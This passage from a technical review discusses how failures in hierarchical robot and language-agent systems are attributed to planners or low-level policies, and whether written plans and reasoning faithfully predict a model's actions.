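Even a perfect planner and verifier can be blamed for failures. In the favourable test on the Franka arm, the overriding rule attributes the loss of 12.4% of all sub-goals to the upper level, a third of all losses in that test. Nearly all of these were sub-goals that the system set aside after a failure and never returned to. *LADDER* notes that they aren't VLM errors, but they would look like planning mistakes to anyone who read only the totals. The opposite happens with GPT-Policy, where all losses count as physical because the system keeps no log of upper-level decisions, even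 though its VLM chooses every movement.

The data behind these labels contains errors. For 504 sampled sub-goals, the simulator's check of whether an object was in place agreed with a separate check of the recorded geometry 73.0% of the time. Some of the objects that *LADDER* lists as slightly off target may therefore have been in the right place. A list of failed sub-goals also misses some failures. In 2.5% of the 14,824 failed episodes, the robot completed every sub-goal but did them in the wrong order or moved an object it should have left alone. These cases made up 32.3% of the failures on tasks with a required order.

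### Repairs that interact

Modules can also depend on one another's faults, so repairing one may make the whole system worse. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues showed this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) with a system that captioned photographs. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote 500 possible captions from those words alone, and a reranker chose the best one. Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct one module's output at a time, passed the corrected output to the next module, and had people rate the final captions for 1,000 pictures.

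| Module corrected | Satisfactory captions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Detector | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Reranker | 73.6 |
| All three | 86.9 |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The three corrections raised the number of satisfactory captions by 18%, 3% and 27%. The exercise cost $1,850, probably much less than building a better version of each module to find out which was worth improving.

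Some corrections made captions worse. For one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed that word, the language model wrote about a person instead, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses. Nushi and colleagues also point out that designers sometimes tune a later module to suppress the errors of an earlier one, so correcting the earlier module can cause new failures.

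In robot hierarchies too, a change that looks justified at one level can make the whole system worse. When Grislain and colleagues adapted only ORCHID's planner to what its policy could do, the sub-goals became easier to reach but the robot completed fewer instructions. When Hu and colleagues gave a VLA extra practice in the test environment, the hierarchy that used it performed worse.

A planner can also mask a weak skill. If a policy grasps a spoon 60% of the time and the planner allows three attempts, the spoon reaches the plate about 94% of the time. The log shows the weakness only as repeated commands, so an engineer who tracks task success may not notice it until somebody shortens the time limit. A planner that has learned which commands its policy executes badly can mask the weakness more completely by never issuing those commands. If the engineer then installs a better policy, the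 planner may keep avoiding commands that now work.

### Finding the mistake in a log of language agents

Researchers who build software agents from language models face the same question, with the advantage that every step is already text. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) describes a hierarchy for text-based worlds such as ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks by typing commands. When the task is to put a credit card on a shelf, the upper agent writes the sub-goal "retrieve creditcard". The lower agent then issues commands such as "go to sidetable 1" and reports after each one whether the sub-goal is complete.

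Park and Kwon attributed 2 of 54 failures on familiar kinds of task, and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones, to a wrong or poor sub-goal. They conclude that most failures come from carrying out the sub-goals, and that improving the lower agent matters more than improving the planner. This agrees with *LADDER*'s favourable test, but the evidence is weaker, because every failure not attributed to the planner counts as a failure of execution. If the lower agent can't carry out a sensible sub-goal, for example, the planner could arguably have chosen an easier one.

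Their other experiments suggest that the conclusion depends on the task. In TextCraft, an agent has to work out a chain of crafting recipes. With a lower agent trained by reinforcement learning, the hierarchy succeeded 35.6% of the time when the upper agent had learned by imitating example plans, and 18.0% when it had also learned by reinforcement. On ALFWorld, switching the upper agent from imitation to reinforcement learning lowered success by only two to four points.

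A growing body of work tries to automate the sorting. The usual method gives a language model the log of a failed run and asks it to name the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a similar definition on 184 failed runs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), it is the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

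$$t^{*} = \min \{\, t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails} \,\}$$

Under these definitions, different levels can be at fault for the same accident. Dropping the carrot is the earliest error, so the policy is at fault under the first definition. But the robot could still pick the carrot up, so failure becomes inevitable only when the planner stops the task or leaves too little time to go back. The planner is therefore at fault under the other definition.

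Current methods identify the agent at fault more accurately than the exact step, and the gap was marked for every method tested in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). This is partly because the agent is much easier to identify. If the lower agent was at fault and took 20 of the 25 steps in a run, a method that picks any of those 20 steps identifies the right agent. Engineers usually need to know the step to make a repair.

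*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a review, describes a more structured method called AgentRx. A language model first writes down conditions that a correct run should satisfy, and the system checks every step against them. A judge then receives the list of violations instead of the raw log. PLANEX made similar checks on Shakey's plans, using handwritten preconditions. A robot hierarchy could use conditions such as "the gripper holds the carrot before moving to the plate", although checking them from camera images is subject to the same errors as a visual verifier.

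### Does a readable sub-goal show what the robot will do?

A supervisor can read a robot's next sub-goal and stop the robot before it does something wrong, but only if its movements follow the sub-goal. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds in a single network, a version of π0 that they trained to write a short plan before it moves. On tasks like those in its training, the written plan was correct every time, but the robot still failed some tasks, mostly because its movements didn't carry out the plan. In one example, the plan correctly named a can of soup as the next object, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

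Their remedy is to check the movement against the text before the robot acts. The network proposes several action sequences, a simulator predicts the result of each, and a VLM picks the one that best matches the written plan. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks, and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of skills, so the right movement was often among the network's proposals. But the method needs a simulator that can copy the current scene. A robot in a kitchen would have to use a learned prediction instead, which would introduce its own errors.

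Agreement between text and movement doesn't prove that the text caused the movement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it outputs a path for the car. They compared the model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The training often brought the path closer to a human driver's even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They call the connection between reasoning and path inconclusive, and the sample is small once divided into categories, but the result gives little reason to treat the text as an account of how the model chose its path.

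Foutter and colleagues then define a consistency score. The reasoning has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "keep lane". They check five pairs, which include scene and description, justification and decision, and decision and path. If $R(u, v)$ is 1 when $v$ is consistent with $u$ and 0 otherwise, the score for a whole trace $\tau$ is

$$F(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u, v)$$

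so a single inconsistent pair makes it zero. Any model that really drives according to its reasoning would score 1, assuming the checks are accurate. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model could compute its path directly from the image and write a matching explanation alongside it. A stronger test is to intervene. If somebody overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", a model that uses its reasoning should turn right.

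In a strict hierarchy, this intervention is simple because the sub-goal is already an input to the policy, so an engineer can change the command and leave the scene as it is. If the policy has learned one habitual movement for that scene, the arm will make the same movement despite the new command. A readable sub-goal therefore shows what the planner commanded, but it predicts the movement only as well as the policy follows instructions. π0.7's policy can also receive the overall task, which is another possible reason for its movement to depart from the current sub-goal.

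A sub-goal written as a sentence leaves out most of what could go wrong during execution. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, "push the plate" would not have shown that π0.5's arm was about to hit an open drawer.

### Debugging an end-to-end policy

End-to-end policies are less opaque than the argument for modular systems suggests. Much of *LADDER*'s analysis uses the simulator's record of where each object went, which doesn't require a planner. On the Franka tasks, π0.5 without a planner put the object in the wrong place for 15.4% of sub-goals and lost its grip before lifting for only 1.7%, compared with 9.5% for Cosmos-3. An engineer can conclude that Cosmos-3 needs better grasping and that π0.5 has more trouble putting objects in the right place. The record doesn't show whether π0.5 misread the instruction or lost track of its progress, but a log of sub-goals would help distinguish the two.

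Researchers can also run controlled experiments on a single network. Fang and colleagues, for example, removed the command to see whether a VLA uses it. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* traced a VLA's trouble with reworded commands to the part that generates movements. This is the same kind of result as tracing a failure to a module, but it took a research project, while an engineer can read a planner's output immediately.

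End-to-end policies can have runtime checks too. Wu and colleagues describe earlier methods that sample several actions and use a learned critic to choose among them. Some of these critics perform poorly in new scenes, and others are trained on artificial preference labels that may not match real success. A VLM that judges whether the carrot is on the plate can also check an end-to-end policy, since it needs only the image and the instruction.

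The usual way to fix an end-to-end policy is to train it on more data, which doesn't require knowing the exact cause of the failure. If the robot keeps dropping spoons, people can record more demonstrations with spoons and retrain it. Foutter and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a similar way, with a reward for consistent reasoning. On artificially altered scenes with rare events, their model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model. But retraining affects the whole network, so an engineer has to test everything again. More data also doesn't always help, as Wagh and colleagues found with demonstrations from hand-off states.

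A hierarchy with a VLA as its low-level policy has the same difficulty. If the plan and the verdicts are correct and the robot still fails, as in most of *LADDER*'s favourable test, the engineer knows the fault is in the low-level policy but must still debug a large neural network. The engineer can, however, replace that network and keep the planner. On the Franka tasks, 90.8% of the objects that π0.5 misplaced, with or without a planner, landed in the wrong container. The figure was 13.3% for PSP-Agent, which uses a VLM to locate each object and motion primitives to move it.

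Nobody appears to have measured directly whether engineers debug hierarchies faster. The nearest evidence is about how much work it takes to change a system. Besides teaching TiPToP to wipe a whiteboard, Shen and colleagues adapted it to a different robot arm within a few hours by describing the arm's geometry and connecting its camera and controller. But they had built the system, planned these extensions, and knew in advance which part to change. A fair comparison would introduce the same fault, such as a slightly shifted camera, into both kinds of system and measure how long engineers who built neither take to find and fix it.
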